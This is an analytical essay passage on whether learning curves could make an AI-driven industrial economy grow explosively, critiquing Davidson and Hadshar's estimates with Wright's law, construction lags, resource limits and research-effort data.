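Doubling times stay constant unless machines become easier to make as industry makes more of them. This improvement doesn't require superhuman AI, since the evidence for it comes from industries run by people. Theodore Wright described it in aircraft manufacturing in 1936.

### How cheaper machines raise the growth rate

In the machine-and-steel economy, two machines in use produce one new machine a year, and growth is 0.40 a year after wear. If engineers halve both the steel and the workshop time that a machine requires, one machine in use produces one new machine a year, and growth rises to 0.90. If they halve only the workshop time, growth rises to just 0.57, because making the steel for each new machine takes as much equipment as before.

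Davidson and Hadshar write that the growth rate will double if robots become twice as easy to make. This is true only if the factories, steelworks and power stations needed to make robots also become twice as easy to build. Robots are only 1.4 percent of output in Binder's fast-growing economy, so the learning curve for buildings, machine tools and metals matters much more than the one for robots.

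### What the learning curves show

Wright's law relates the cost c of a product to x, the total number ever made:

c = B·x^(−w),

where B and w are constants for each product. Cost halves after 1/w doublings of x. In space launch, for example, *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that a 1 percent increase in the total payload sent to space goes with a 0.34 percent fall in cost per kilogram. Each doubling therefore cuts the cost by about 21 percent, and the cost halves after about three doublings.

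Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data for robots, so they collected figures for other products.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |

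They conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. But ARK Invest, an investment firm, gives no raw data for its robot estimate, and the hardware figures are less relevant than they look because they come from a database that includes memory chips and transistors, which probably improved faster than excavators or furnaces.

### Why the equation reaches infinity

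Suppose the economy starts with a one-year doubling time, and cost halves with every n doublings of its capital K. If K starts at 1, the growth rate is 0.69·K^(1/n), so

dK/dt = 0.69·K^(1 + 1/n).

The solution is

K = (1 − t/T)^(−n), where T = n/0.69.

If n is 3, T is about 4.3 years. The first doubling takes nearly 11 months, and each later one takes 79 percent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore take about 4.3 years in total, so K becomes infinite at that point.

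No economy can become infinite, so the equation must fail before then. Construction lags would slow growth first. The new capital that starts work today depends on what the economy could build some months ago, which is always finite, so with any fixed lag the economy never becomes infinite. Resource limits would come next. Without a lag, the economy would triple in 16 months, by which time oil would be running out on Binder's more pessimistic estimate. After 2.3 years it would reach ten times its present size, at which point copper would run short.

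The table assumes an average lag of half a year and again starts from a one-year doubling time. The last two columns use the lag formula for steady growth, so they are approximate.

| Doublings needed to halve cost | Date of infinity with no lag | Doubling time at 8 times present size | Doubling time at 256 times present size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 years | 3.5 months | 5 weeks |
| 3 | 4.3 years | 7 months | 4 months |
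| 6 | 8.7 years | 9 months | 6 months |
| 12 | 17 years | 11 months | 9 months |

Growth speeds up in every row, but much less than the equation implies. Experience could also shorten the lags, as it did for Liberty ships, which would make growth faster than the table shows. The economy also has to complete its change of mix before any of these periods begin.

### Volume, time or research

Learning curves don't prove that making more of something makes it cheaper. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested several possible laws on 62 technologies by using earlier data to predict later costs. Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, did best, but a rule that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year did nearly as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage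 for Wright's law.

The two rules perform alike because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. Suppose a product's total output doubles every three years and four months, and its cost halves every ten years. These figures fit both a rule that cost halves every three doublings of output and a rule that it halves every ten years. If output starts doubling every year, the first rule predicts that cost will halve in three years, while the second still predicts ten. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites work by the economist William Nordhaus showing that separating learning from outside technical progress is a fundamental statistical problem.

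The Second World War is a better test, because military needs largely determined how much factories made. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) finds from a large collection of wartime data that experience and outside technical progress contributed about equally to falling costs. If the same split applies to other learning curves, halving costs through experience alone would take about six doublings instead of three. Outside progress would continue, but more production wouldn't necessarily speed it up.

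Costs in dollars also include wages, so part of the fall in costs may come from replacing workers with machines, which would not help once labour is nearly free. This could explain why America's self-reproduction rate fell after 1947 even though its industry improved. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* cites evidence that about half of technological progress saves labour and the rest saves all inputs equally. Correcting for this would also double the number of doublings needed, and the two corrections together would raise it from three to twelve. Twelve is probably too pessimistic, because engineers would try much harder to save capital once it was the main cost.

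Gains from learning can also reach a limit. *The real cost of sequencing* describes long trends such as Moore's law as a chain of S-curves, in which each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again until another replaces it. Steelmaking and aluminium smelting may already be near the top of their S-curves. According to *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, the best plants use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry requires, and that ratio has barely changed in decades.

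### What many human-level researchers could add

Davidson and Hadshar's figures for computer chips and the whole economy come from a study of research, not production. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compare technical progress with research effort and find that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled slightly more than four times while density doubled over 20 times, and dividing the first number by the second gives the figure of 0.2 for chips. This figure doesn't mean that chip makers can halve costs by raising production 15 percent.

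Across the whole economy, productivity grows by about 1.5 percent a year, while each researcher's contribution to that growth falls by about 5 percent a year. Research effort therefore has to double about 3.3 times (5 divided by 1.5) for productivity to double once. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge the difference and assume that research on robots doubles each time the number of robots does. The assumption is reasonable if AI researchers run on computers that multiply along with everything else, but it means the acceleration they describe depends on research as well as experience.

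Human-level AI could supply far more researchers than there are now, but extra researchers working at the same time may duplicate each other's work. To allow for this, Bloom, Jones and colleagues also try a version in which research input is the number of researchers raised to the power 0.75, a value they assume rather than estimate. A hundred times as many researchers then do only about 32 times as much useful research.

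These figures roughly imply that a sudden hundredfold increase in research effort would double productivity in about two years without duplication, or a little over four with it. If the number of researchers then stayed the same, the next doubling would take about 18 years without duplication, or 29 with it, because ideas would have become harder to find. A large population of human-level researchers could therefore bring a big early gain, but sustained acceleration would require the population to keep growing.

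The calculation assumes that laboratories and test plants also multiply a hundredfold. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that new machines come from a large system of advanced tools in which human ingenuity is only one component. Computers already do design calculations that no person could, without causing an abrupt explosion. This is a good reason to doubt that more thinking alone would cause one, but it is a weaker objection to an industrial explosion, in which the tools multiply too.

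Some experiments would still take as long as they do now. Binder's design for a fast-growing solar power system needs a battery catalyst to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Running many tests in parallel would show which version works best, and testing under harsher conditions might reveal some faults early. But a full test would still take a year, and an economy that doubled annually would have to choose the catalyst for half of its batteries before the test ended. Fast growth could leave less time to learn from each generation of machines before building the next.

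### Whether smarter workers learn more from each machine

A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's essay objected that a learning curve measured on human industry should not apply to superintelligent AI, which would need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience. One of the essay's authors replied that smarter workers might learn ten times as much from each robot they made, but only as a one-off gain. If people would reach a given doubling time after making 100 billion robots, superintelligence would reach it after 10 billion, and further progress would follow the same curve.

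In Wright's law, learning ten times as much from each unit has the same effect as multiplying cumulative production, x, by ten. If cost halves with every three doublings of x, this lowers cost by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. The exponent w, which determines how much each further doubling lowers cost, stays the same.

The reader answered that the gap could keep widening. Modern engineers can build a sound rope bridge on the first try, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. The author accepted that people might plateau where superintelligence would not, and that better ways of organizing research could produce very large gains.

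The disagreement matters less for human-level AI. The rope bridge shows the value of physics and precise measurement, which human-level AI would already have. Such AI could still learn more from each unit than today's companies do, because developers could copy what one system learned in one factory to all the others. If ten companies each learned only from their own output, and AI let them pool that experience, each would have ten times as much and could cut costs by the same factor of 2.2. The real gain would be smaller, since companies already copy each other and hire each other's engineers. An estimate without superhuman AI excludes any learning beyond this, as well as the factor of 2 to 4 that Davidson and Hadshar allow for superhuman direction of factories.

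### Doubling in days or weeks

Davidson and Hadshar support their fastest doubling times with examples from biology. A fruit fly takes a week to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could therefore become about 200 in eight days, doubling roughly every day. Rats, which are stronger and more intelligent, can double their population in about six weeks.

These examples show that physics allows complex things to reproduce quickly, but not that industry could do the same. Flies eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas an industrial economy has to mine and refine its own materials. Flies also make only more flies. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that artificial replicators could switch from copying themselves to building more complex machines, but nobody knows how to make such replicators. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone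 Builds It, argues that living things are far from the limits of what is possible, but it says the extraordinary machines it describes would come from "entities clever enough" to use biology's machinery in ways people have not. Superhuman AI may be able to build such machines, but the argument doesn't show that human-level AI could.

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate these speeds by extending learning curves. They estimate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10^14 humanoid robots, about 12,500 for every person alive. At the time of their writing, people had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids, so the total could grow a billionfold, or 30 doublings. Starting from a one-year doubling time, they get doubling times of a few days if cost halves every five doublings, a few hours if it halves every three, and less than a second if it halves every doubling. The last result is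 physically absurd, which is a reason to distrust learning curves extended this far.

A more basic problem with the calculation is that robots have room for 30 doublings only because there are so few of them now. Factories, steelworks and power stations already exist in huge numbers, and solar panels covering all of Earth's land would allow only a little over eight doublings of energy use. If cost halves every three doublings, eight doublings cut it by a factor of about six. The economy would then double in about two months with no construction lag, or about four months with the half-year lag. Davidson and Hadshar warn that another type of capital with a less favourable learning curve could slow the growth of robots. But even with an equally favourable curve, other capital would run out of room to grow long before it reached the speeds implied by 30 doublings.

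Binder reaches doubling times of weeks by redesigning the equipment instead of extending a trend. His system uses thin plastic solar panels and iron-air batteries built to last one year. He estimates that it could double about every 16 days, counting factories, supply delays and 1,000 km power lines. He warns that vehicles, robots and chips might be harder to make this quickly. The design assumes decades' worth of advances, but nothing in it obviously requires a superhuman mind, so a large population of human-level engineers might eventually make those advances. Superhuman ability would matter most if the redesign had to be ready within the first few doublings.

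Very small machines would face some of the same limits. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity, maintain large stable structures or send energy over long distances. Binder argues that if nanotechnology stored power overnight and moved it across a country, it would still have to spend energy on batteries and power lines, so doubling would still take weeks. If it could do everything locally, he can't rule out doubling in several days.
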